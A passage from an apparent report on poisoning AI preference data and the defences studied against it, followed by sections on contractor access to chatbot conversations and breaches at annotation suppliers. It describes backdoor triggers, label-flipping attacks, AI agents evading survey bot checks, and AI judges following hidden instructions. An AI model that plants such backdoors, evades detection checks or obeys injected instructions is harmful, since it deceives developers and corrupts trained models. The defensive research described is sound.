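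Suppliers can also hide test questions among the real ones. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that passed 99.8% of such tests, including logic puzzles, across 6,000 trials. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with tests of respondents' behaviour, such as their typing rhythm and whether they follow instructions in transparent text that only software reads. The five best tests together flagged every commercial AI agent that had only simple instructions, but also wrongly flagged 2.4% of the 211 people who took the survey in person. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk.

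The Mechanical Turk figure is much higher than the 16% in the analysis that Retraction Watch described. Prolific funded that analysis, and Westwood objected that nobody outside the company could verify the detection tool. Some participants who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests may also have been humans pasting in answers.

The tests never caught one agent whose designer knew them in advance. Using it to complete a survey that paid $1 cost $6.23, so it would have lost money. Expert annotation can take hours per task and pays much more, so cost is a weaker deterrent there, and a saboteur may not care about profit. Hidden questions are even less effective against someone planting a backdoor, who can answer all of them honestly because none contains the secret trigger.

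### Dividing the work

When several people rate each pair of responses and the majority decides, a saboteur needs other raters to agree. If 5% of annotators collude and the supplier assigns three people at random to each pair, the colluders hold a majority on 3(0.05)² − 2(0.05)³ of the pairs, or about 0.7%. But when honest annotators are equally likely to choose either response, one colluder among three wins 75% of the time, because only one of the other two has to agree. Wang and colleagues' attack on answer length reversed the labels on close pairs, where honest raters are most likely to split. Collecting three ratings instead of one also triples the cost and shows any personal data in the pair to two more people.

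Another option is to have one person write the prompt and a different person rate the answers, so that a rater cannot add a trigger. Rando and Tramèr note that Anthropic did not explore this in 2022 because a single annotator per prompt had given good results. Separating the roles doesn't stop an attacker who can change only labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* describes this as the most realistic kind of attacker, and its method can reduce the number of labels a planned attack must flip without changing the resulting reward function. Such an attacker could also use a trigger that is already in the data, as Wang and colleagues did with the word "How".

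A developer can also cap each person's influence. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT by taking at most 200 prompts per user. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that limits how far one annotator's labels can move the result. It estimates a separate reward for each annotator, expressed as weights on features of an answer, and takes the median of each weight. Suppose four honest annotators' labels imply weights on politeness of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and a saboteur's labels imply −10. The average is −1.72, which would teach the model to be rude, but the median is 0.3.

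Taking the median of annotators' estimated weights makes lying nearly useless to a single annotator. Lying can still have some effect because each set of weights is only an estimate. The developer needs enough labels from each person to make that estimate, which rules out most casual voters, and must record who gave which label. One person with many accounts can still move the median, so the method depends on identity checks. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a trained model, would similarly restrict an attacker.

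### Filters and minority views

Anomaly filters remove labels or annotators that don't fit the rest of the data. *SAFER* lists preference-data filters that use rules of thumb or compare the judgments of several models. It also proposes examining the features inside a reward model to find problematic labels. Filters can fail when poisoned examples look like ordinary material on their topic.

The main objection to filters is that they treat honest disagreement as dishonesty. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods of ranking annotators by reliability, removing the lowest-ranked ones. They used two datasets in which earlier researchers had already identified the spammers. One contained safety ratings by 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other survey answers from 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers.

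On the safety ratings, treating every annotator as honest would have classified 85% of them correctly. Two of the methods improved on this when they removed a few per cent of annotators, but became less accurate as they removed more. On the Mechanical Turk data, no method did better than removing nobody. The filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority and kept the spammers.

Fleisig and colleagues found that most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, but many filters are designed to catch random clicking. Someone who always chooses the most common answer often agrees with others, and so looks reliable. A filter that rewards agreement would presumably also favour a saboteur who votes with the majority on everything except a few chosen pairs.

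One response is to remove very few annotators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend less than 5%. Another is to judge annotators by measures such as attention checks or time spent on each task, rather than by their opinions, although this means monitoring them more closely. A third is the statistical model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), which infers a separate correct label for each group of annotators and judges people's reliability against their own group. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one correct answer for everyone.

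The model was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had less data. With five labels per item, each item had on average only one from the minority, so a single dishonest member might strongly influence what the developer believes that group thinks. The developer also has to collect information about annotators' backgrounds, and then has more personal data to protect. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could instead infer groups from annotators' behaviour, but saboteurs who vote alike might then be mistaken for a community with its own opinion.

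### Trimming the most dangerous pairs

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a defence, Trim-K Robust-DPO, that ignores which answer won and so does not single out unusual opinions. It relies on the constant shift that a reversed label causes in a log-linear model, which is β times d, the difference between the two answers' features. A developer can work out the size of that shift for every pair before training:

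s = β‖d‖

‖d‖ is the length of d. For the two letters to the landlord, with β = 0.5 and d = (0.8, −0.4), the score s is 0.45. Reversing a label changes d to −d, which has the same length, so an attacker who only reverses labels can't alter the scores.

The developer next chooses K, the largest number of reversed labels to guard against, then deletes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO). A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those K pairs but gives the pair at rank r a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). A larger τ reduces the pairs' weights less.

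Neither version tries to identify the reversed labels. Some may survive, but none of the survivors can shift the total gradient by more than δ, the highest score that remains. If the dataset had N pairs, the average gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most:

B + Kδ / (N − K)

The second term covers the surviving reversals. B is the bias from deleting honest information. Yang and colleagues prove that B is at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the deleted scores. Without any defence, K reversals can shift the average gradient by at most S/N, which is smaller than this limit on B alone. So the guarantee a developer can calculate from the scores is never better than the one for ordinary DPO. Trim-K helps when B is much smaller than its limit, which happens when the deleted pairs would have taught the model much the same as the others.

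Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs of answers from Reddit and reversed 30% of the labels, as a stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They compared each trained model with one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. The table gives the KL divergence between the two models over 100 candidate answers per prompt, where 0 means no difference.

| Training method | No attack | Random reversals | Highest-scoring pairs reversed | Reversals aimed at a target |
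|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best against an attacker who reversed exactly the pairs it deletes. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, as Trim-K produced the same figure when it deleted those pairs from clean data. In the last column, the attacker chose pairs whose shifts added up to a particular target. Trim-K deleted only 42% of these pairs and did slightly worse than no defence.

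A penalty for moving far from the starting model helped much more against the targeted attack, and adding trimming helped slightly further. But the penalty also made the model perform worse when there was no attack. WDPO, a method designed to handle shifts in a dataset's preferences, showed a similar pattern and did best against the targeted attack.

The noise-corrected method assumes that labels were reversed at random and at a known rate. It was the best method when that was true and the worst against the targeted attack, which suggests that a developer who tests defences only on random errors could choose the wrong one.

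In earlier experiments, most successful attacks on preference data poisoned 5% of the pairs or fewer. Yang and colleagues ran smaller tests on three datasets with a targeted attack that reversed 5% of the pairs. In those tests, Trim-K with the penalty left the model further from the clean one than ordinary DPO did. On the Reddit data, the distances were 0.030 with Trim-K and 0.015 with ordinary DPO. The guarantee also fails if the developer sets K too low. The experiments used simple models trained on features from a small language model, not chatbots, and none of the attacks used a trigger.

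### Searching the finished model for triggers

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training by searching for its trigger, text that makes the model comply with many different harmful requests. Trying every possible trigger works only for very short ones. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives 30,000 one-token triggers but more than 10³¹ sequences of seven tokens, and Sanderson and colleagues used a seven-word English sentence as their trigger. A developer with access to the model's parameters can use gradients to guide the search, as attackers do to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. However, the search may find an ordinary jailbreak instead of a planted trigger. Rando and Tramèr released a set of poisoned models on which researchers can test detection methods.

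Such a search can't find an attack that has no trigger, such as planted praise for a company. It could also miss a backdoor that clean training has suppressed. But in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor that clean DPO largely suppressed did not return when a later stage was poisoned.

### Replacing human raters

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because there are no preference labels to poison when a program checks the model's answers. They mention one way to poison GRPO, in which untrusted computers generate the answers used in training.

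However, the protection comes from the checkable reward, not from GRPO itself. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on image generators that adds poisoned preference pairs, which can corrupt a model through the reward that GRPO maximises. No program can check whether a picture is attractive, so developers of image generators still depend on preferences. None of the models surveyed in the paper had explicitly reported using RLHF before May 2025, but every one with a public technical report since August 2025 had used it. Even for mathematics and code, people may write the tests, and the example answers for supervised fine-tuning can still be poisoned.

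An AI judge can assess responses to tasks that have no checkable answer, but the developer then has to trust the judge, its training data and its instructions. A judge trained on poisoned preferences could apply the attacker's choices to far more responses than an annotator could rate. It may also follow instructions in the text it is assessing. Zhang and colleagues used hidden instructions to catch AI agents filling in surveys, and this worked because the agents often followed them. Judging responses is a different task, but an AI judge also reads text from people the developer has no reason to trust.

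### What developers disclose

Developers publish few details of the defences they use. OpenAI has published its cap on InstructGPT prompts but not the weight it gave to votes on GPT-4o, and Cursor's posts mention no filter for malicious users. For four of the 14 image generators in *The Alignment Illusion*, it was unclear whether the developer had used RLHF at all.

Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret. Only one AI agent always evaded Zhang and colleagues' tests, and its designer had seen the tests. But developers could disclose how many people rate each pair of answers, or whether the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, without revealing any test questions.

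## Personal data in proprietary training sets and who reads it

The annotators who rate a conversation, and those who check their ratings, read any information it contains about people who never agreed to let them see it. For example, a tenant who has accepted a chatbot's terms may ask for help with a letter that includes details about their landlord, who hasn't accepted those terms.

The personal data in private training sets comes mainly from four sources. In each, the person who agrees to the use of a record is often not the person the record describes.

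| Origin | Example | Who agrees | Whether the people described know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' chats and ratings | Contractors read ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI | The user, through account settings | Users can find out from a help page; people they write about normally can't |
| Contractors' files | OpenAI asks for real work from earlier jobs | The contractor | Former employers and clients depend on the contractor to tell them |
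| Employers' and customers' records | Tumblr staff compiled users' data for a deal with OpenAI and Midjourney | The company that holds the records | The evidence for the deal came from internal documents |
| Hospital records | Hospitals use ChatGPT for Healthcare | The hospital, if it chooses to share data | Patients depend on the hospital to tell them |

404 Media obtained the documents about Tumblr, a blogging platform. They cover preparing the data, so they don't show what either buyer trained on it.

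The hospital entry describes a rule rather than a known case of training. By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data, including data from ChatGPT for Healthcare, but organisations can choose to share data where that option is available. OpenAI invites companies that build on its models to share their prompts and answers, and the data they used to test or fine-tune a model. The organisation controls these settings, even when the data is about its customers or staff.

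The same medical record can therefore fall under different rules depending on which account it is uploaded to. By default, OpenAI does not train on a discharge letter in a hospital's workspace. If the patient uploads the letter to a personal ChatGPT account to ask what it means, or a doctor pastes it into one, OpenAI may train on it unless the account holder has opted out.

### What Meta's contractors saw

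On August 6, 2025, Business Insider published accounts from four contract workers who had reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot. Meta had hired them through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to train AI. The workers had repeatedly seen users' names, phone numbers, email addresses, gender and hobbies, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI allegedly linked to widespread privacy concerns*. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that some users treated the chatbot as a friend or romantic partner and sent it selfies and explicit photos.

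The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data* describes documents in which Meta itself supplied names, locations and hobbies for some conversations, reportedly so that the chatbot could give more personal replies. Meta's privacy policies discourage people from telling the chatbot personal details, but a user who followed that advice could still have been identifiable in those conversations.

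Meta did not deny that contractors see personal information, but told Smith that "we intentionally limit what personal information they see" and that it instructs contractors how to handle what they encounter. It added that contractors on personalisation projects may access certain personal information under its published policies. A rater can hardly judge whether a reply suits a particular person without knowing something about that person, so a developer who wants human ratings of personalised answers has to show raters some of the personal information it would otherwise remove.

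The workers also said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar ones for other clients. But four people who each saw only a few projects can't establish how common it was across a service with a billion monthly users. The documents are stronger evidence, at least for the claim that Meta sometimes added identifying details on purpose.

The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident, meaning harm has occurred, rather than a hazard. It counts the contractors' access to identifiable conversations as a violation of privacy rights. On that view, the users suffered harm whether or not any contractor misused what they saw.

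Human review of private material is older than chatbots. Smith recalls reports that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive recordings from Siri and that thousands of Amazon workers transcribed clips from Alexa. Microsoft's contractors heard children whose Xbox consoles had switched on by accident. Facebook paid contractors to transcribe audio chats and said in 2019 that it had paused the practice. Chatbot users type their words deliberately, but they may be no more aware that a person could read them than the children were that someone was listening.

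### Project Lily

On September 14, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox had seen internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies and can see whole conversations, some of which contain sensitive personal information.

Much of the reviewers' work concerns tone, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which gives more detail from Cox's investigation. Reviewers check whether ChatGPT answered the request, and look for condescension, emojis, flattery and what the instructions call "AI-speak". ChatGPT may say that it found information, but it must not claim to know how something feels or to have tastes "as a chef". Reviewers mark only obvious factual errors, and separate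 safety teams look for threats of violence or self-harm. The work reportedly paid more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called it "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted one another.

OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to try to remove personal information from conversations before the reviewers receive them. It also does not show the reviewers usernames. OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through, and Tech Times UK reports that this happens especially in shorter conversations.

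Reviewers may also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the summary appears above the prompt and sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. As at Meta, this probably helps reviewers judge personalised replies, but it also weakens the protection of hiding the username. A question about a rash reveals little about who asked it, but if the summary adds that this person teaches at a school in a small town and is going through a divorce, a reviewer who lives nearby might recognise them. The reviewer would also have learned about the divorce, which came up in a different conversation.

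Someone who works with the prompts told Cox, of 404 Media, that users probably have no idea that contractors read their chats. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users this. OpenAI did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page, as Constantin reports.

OpenAI's help pages disclose that a limited number of its staff and outside service providers may read content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. These readers must first complete security and privacy training. Anyone who found this disclosure would learn that an outsider might read a chat, but not that OpenAI employs hundreds of such reviewers or that a reviewer may also see a summary of other chats.

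Days after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that strangers at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The figure is arithmetically plausible, since if 500 contractors each read 50 conversations a day, they would read a million in 40 working days. It is harder to settle whether a help page and an account setting amount to consent, a question that overlaps with a company's legal duty to inform the people whose data it collects.

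### Files from earlier jobs

Conversations with a chatbot seldom contain the finished product of a week's office work. In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI was asking contractors for such work, partly through Handshake AI, a training data company. According to Hills in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples*, each submission pairs the original request, such as a manager's instructions, with the work the contractor produced in response. Storyboard18 reports that OpenAI asked for the files themselves, including Word documents, PDFs, presentations, spreadsheets and code repositories, rather than summaries.

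Contractors must remove proprietary and personal information before uploading anything. OpenAI gave them a tool for this called "Superstar Scrubbing", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*.

The contractor often has no right to share the file. An accountant who wrote a plan to rescue a struggling restaurant may have promised the accounting firm to keep it confidential. The restaurant's owner gave the firm the accounts only so that it could write the plan, and the staff whose jobs the plan would cut may never have seen it. Only the accountant deals with OpenAI, so the accountant has to decide for everyone else what is safe to share.

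Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 see significant intellectual property risks in relying on contractors to recognise and remove confidential material. Software can help with names and phone numbers, which follow recognisable patterns, but it has much more difficulty recognising that a table of prices is a trade secret. A contractor who left the firm years ago may not know either. Removing too much also makes the files less useful, because OpenAI asked for real files to capture the context of real work. A restaurant's rescue plan, for example, no longer makes sense if the accountant deletes its debts, rent and staff costs.

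Hills describes the files as material for testing AI agents, while Outlook Business reports that they are for both training and testing. A model can't memorize a file that OpenAI uses only for testing. But the staff who prepare the test may still read the file, and a former employer might object to that alone.

### Default settings compared

The leading chatbot companies all let people read some users' conversations, but they give users different amounts of control. These are the main rules for personal accounts at three of them:

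| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's main control | A training setting, on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts | A training setting on which users must make a choice | Activity saving, which users can switch off |
| Human review to improve the model | By staff and outside providers, unless the user opts out | For users who allow training, after Anthropic removes account identifiers | Of some saved chats, partly by outside providers |
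| Effect of sending feedback | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | Google receives the last 24 hours of chats, even if saving is off |
| Retention | Deleted chats disappear within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already separated them from the account or must keep them | Deleted chats leave storage within 30 days; Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training | Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity |

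Meta appears to offer the least choice. In November 2025, PolitiFact found that users could opt out of Google's and LinkedIn's AI features but not Meta's AI tool. The finding was about the features rather than training specifically, but Meta does review conversations to improve its AI. The safest way to keep something from its reviewers is therefore not to tell the chatbot.

Anthropic was stricter about training on users' chats until 2025, when it began asking users for permission and required everyone to choose by October 8 to keep using Claude. A required choice is better evidence of consent than a setting users may never have opened, although people who want to get back to work may click through without considering it. The new terms covered new and resumed chats, so if a user allowed training and then reopened an old conversation, the terms applied to that conversation too.

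Switching off OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" setting affects only new conversations. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes separate controls for voice recordings and for the files and other context that its programming tool, Codex, works with. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even when the setting is off. OpenAI says this helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. Its staff and providers may still read an opted-out user's chats for the three purposes other than improving the model.

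Users' ability to delete their data has a similar gap. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) exempts from deletion any conversations that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account to improve its models. This separation protects the user's identity, but it also prevents the user from withdrawing the copy that matters most for training.

Anthropic and Google collect different data when a user rates an answer, and few users are likely to notice the difference. When someone rates an answer from Claude, Anthropic collects anything the user has copied into the chat, but not the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive. Google's feedback includes content from connected apps, so a thumbs-down can send more of other people's documents to Google than to Anthropic.

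OpenAI and Anthropic each offer a mode that keeps a chat out of training even if the user's main setting allows it. OpenAI calls this temporary chat and may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic calls its mode incognito.

### Why developers want real conversations

Developers could avoid much of this by training only on invented conversations, written by annotators or by another model. OpenAI argues that real conversations make its models more accurate, more capable and safer, because they expose the models to real problems and show what users need. It does not quantify the benefit, but the argument is plausible. Annotators usually know what their test prompts are meant to test, whereas real users send half a sentence, change the subject, or confide something and ask the chatbot to keep it secret. A model that generates prompts may also avoid situations it handles badly.

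The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users supports both sides of this argument. Its faults became clear only in real use, but users' votes had probably made them worse.

Most critics of Project Lily object to the lack of consent, and that objection stands even if the conversations are useful. OpenAI could ask for volunteers. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, so if only 1% agreed, nine million people would supply conversations, far more than hundreds of contractors could read. OpenAI therefore doesn't need a setting that is on by default to support human review at this scale. The default matters more for automated training, which can use much more data.

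The main difficulty with volunteers is that they may not be typical. People who agree to let strangers read their chats probably discuss illness, debt and divorce less than other people do, or more guardedly, and a bad answer on these subjects can do serious harm. A prominent notice would have a similar effect, because users who know about the reviewers may hold back. But if people would write differently once they knew, they have not really agreed to the present arrangement. OpenAI has been more open in the past. For example, it showed a recurring notice to the customers whose prompts it used to train InstructGPT.

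Consent is weaker still for children. Parents can manage the training setting on a teenager's account only if they link the account. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports that a proposed class action filed in California in October 2026 accuses OpenAI of training on sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent.

### A friend's illness

Better settings would help users, but not the people they write about. For example, a man might ask ChatGPT how to support his friend Maria, who has just learned that she has multiple sclerosis and hasn't told her employer. He has left the training setting on and wouldn't mind if a reviewer read the conversation, but nobody has asked Maria, and she has no setting she could use to refuse.

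OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information "that you would not want reviewed or used". The warning is addressed to the user, who in this case has no objection. If he thought about Maria's wishes, he might leave out her name. That would help a great deal, because a stranger who reads that somebody's friend has multiple sclerosis learns almost nothing about her. But good advice depends on details such as her job, her children and how far the disease has progressed. An acquaintance could work out who she is from enough of these details and a summary that mentions where the man lives. It is unlikely that any of a few hundred reviewers would know her, but if one did, she could lose control over who at work hears about her illness.

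Maria may have rights of her own. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who do not use its products, and OpenAI accepts requests to delete or correct personal data, depending on where a person lives. To make such a request, Maria would have to know that the conversation exists. The company would then have to find it among chats stored under other people's accounts or under no account. OpenAI promises not to re-identify data it has de-identified, which protects Maria from curious staff but may also make her record impossible to find.

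People have always discussed their friends' illnesses with doctors, helplines and other friends, usually without permission and often out of kindness. If the man had to get Maria's consent first, he might never ask for help. This is a good reason to let the chatbot answer him, but a much weaker one for showing the conversation to a contractor or training on it afterwards, because he gets his advice either way. He could use a temporary chat or switch off training beforehand, but if he then clicks thumbs up on the advice, OpenAI may train on what he wrote about Maria anyway.

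## Breaches and worker surveillance at feedback suppliers

A large feedback supplier works for several competing AI developers. Its systems may hold each client's rating instructions and training data, along with the annotators' identity documents, job interviews and screen recordings. An intruder who breaches one supplier may therefore reach material that would otherwise require separate attacks on several AI companies.

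### Rivals with the same supplier

Mercor has recruited experts for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Scale AI, which runs Outlier, counts the same four companies, xAI and the US government among its clients, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) by noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna.

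A client's instructions may be worth more to a competitor than its data. As The Next Web points out, it is easier to copy a dataset than to work out how a company trains its models. Instructions could also help a saboteur. For instance, anyone who stole the guidelines for reviewers on OpenAI projects might learn how the reviewers spot AI-written work.

Clients also have reason to worry about who owns a supplier. Meta, a client of Scale, bought 49% of the company in June 2025 (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026), while Scale was also handling projects for Meta's rivals. OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale by June 19 (Metz, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025).

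Suppliers can also expose data through carelessness. In 2025, Scale left project documents publicly accessible. noyb also cites a report in the magazine *Inc.* about a leaked Scale database with details of projects for Meta, Google and xAI.

### How an intruder got into Mercor

The March 2026 attack on Mercor began with third-party software. According to The Next Web, a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and through it obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The group used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library in the public repository from which Python programmers download packages.

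One version ran its hidden code when a program loaded LiteLLM, while the other ran it whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. Both collected access keys and credentials for cloud services and databases and sent them to the attackers. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because victims install the malicious code themselves from a source they trust.

The Next Web dates the malicious versions of LiteLLM to March 27 and says they were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM gives the date as March 24, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. The earlier date fits better with Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, which says the intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems between March 24 and March 30.

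Access may have lasted so much longer than the packages because stolen credentials work until someone changes them. In a public update on June 25, Mercor (2026) said it had taken steps including regularly replacing all its credentials and auditing the outside software it depends on.

### Four terabytes or a "very limited subset"

By April 2, Mercor had confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" hit through LiteLLM, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The company did not answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$, an extortion gang that claimed to have Mercor's data. It was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, but security researchers thought the gang had begun working with TeamPCP.

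Reports differ on how much data the gang claimed to have taken. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* says hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan reported a claim of up to 4 terabytes. The Next Web uses court filings and the hackers' statements to break the larger figure down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. It attributes the total to Mercor's findings, but neither of Mercor's June statements gives a total.

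Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that the gang had some data, but not how much. Lapsus$ was auctioning the stolen files, so it had a reason to exaggerate the amount.

Mercor finished its investigation in June and confirmed that the intruder had downloaded data. Its account is much narrower than the others:

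| | Mercor, June 2026 | Attackers, plaintiffs and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | No figure | Up to 4 terabytes |
| People affected | "Only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 contractors and customers |
| Kinds of personal data | "Sensitive information", specified in each person's letter | Social Security numbers, interviews, facial biometrics, screenshots |
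| Clients' data | "Very limited" impact | Possibly datasets and details of secret projects |
| Misuse | No evidence of fraud | Lapsus$ put the data up for auction |

The two descriptions of how many people were affected do not necessarily conflict, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. Mercor's explanation for the limited effect on clients is also plausible. Many clients have annotators work on the client's own platform, so the finished labels may never reach Mercor's systems. But this may not apply to every client, and a supplier's staff can discuss a client's project on Slack wherever the labels are stored. The reports that training secrets leaked remain unconfirmed.

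Mercor did not address in either of its June statements whether the intruder could have changed any training data. Nothing suggests that this happened, and an extortion gang makes money by copying files rather than quietly editing them. Still, an intruder who could edit a supplier's stored examples would be better placed to poison a model than any single annotator, because the intruder could alter many people's work and would not have to get past the checks on new submissions.

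### Meta's exit and the lawsuits

Meta had suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely by April 4. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, according to The Next Web.

Meta has since ended its relationship with Mercor as part of its security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement on June 25 that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months, unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab or Meta left later. The breach does not seem to have stopped Mercor's growth, since the company has been planning an office in Asia.

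Workers began suing on April 1. Lisa Gill filed a proposed class action in federal court in Northern California, alleging that poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. HR Dive counted at least four such cases in that court in April, all brought by contractors who had found work through Mercor. The Wall Street Journal soon counted at least seven suits, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*.

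A suit in Texas also names Delve Technologies and Berrie AI, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Berrie AI develops LiteLLM, so the case could test whether the maker of a free library shares responsibility for what attackers do through it.

Some of the suits object to how much data Mercor collected. One, filed on April 21, alleges that Mercor's platform centralised a wide range of sensitive data, including recorded interviews with an AI and facial biometrics, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms that brought the suit. Other plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' activity, trained AI systems on interview recordings without adequate disclosure, and unlawfully shared background checks with partners. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law, Teiss reports.

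Mercor offered the affected workers two years of free credit monitoring if they signed up by October 1. The monitoring could alert someone to a loan taken out in their name, but it does much less for a person whose face scan has leaked, because they can't change their face.

### The complaints against Outlier

Workers can object to a supplier's data collection even without a theft like the one that led to the Mercor suits. On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints concern tracking, identity checks and data requests that Scale allegedly ignored.

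According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research group that supported the complaints, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session.

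*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports noyb's allegation that trackers associated with TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook and other outside companies send out workers' IP addresses, identifiers and details of the pages they are using. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Scale's other clients might have the same concern about Facebook, since its parent company, Meta, owns nearly half of Scale and competes with them. How much Meta could learn this way would depend on whether the page details identify a client's project.

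Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a company that verifies identities. The complaints describe these checks as invasive and say that workers have to repeat them without explanation. noyb also alleges that four of the workers asked Scale for the personal data it held about them and received no answer.

According to Rijo, Scale told The Register that the allegations were unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. Scale told Reuters that verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and ensure accurate payment. It also said that it does not sell workers' personal data or use it to train clients' models.

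noyb wants the regulators to fine Scale and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. None had ruled by October 28, according to Rijo, and Popular AI wrote on November 3 that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

### What Scale says it collects

Scale AI's policies confirm some of the collection that noyb alleges, but not all of the tracking. Its *Privacy Policy* allows the company and its service providers to collect, store and analyse selfies and images of identity documents, both when a worker signs up and "at regular intervals thereafter". They may also measure the worker's face. In certain circumstances, workers may be able to choose how they are verified.

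Popular AI sets out how long Outlier keeps the data, from its privacy policy and a separate notice on screen monitoring:

| Data | How often Outlier collects it | How long Outlier keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents, selfies and face measurements | At sign-up and at intervals | Up to two years after the worker's last contact |
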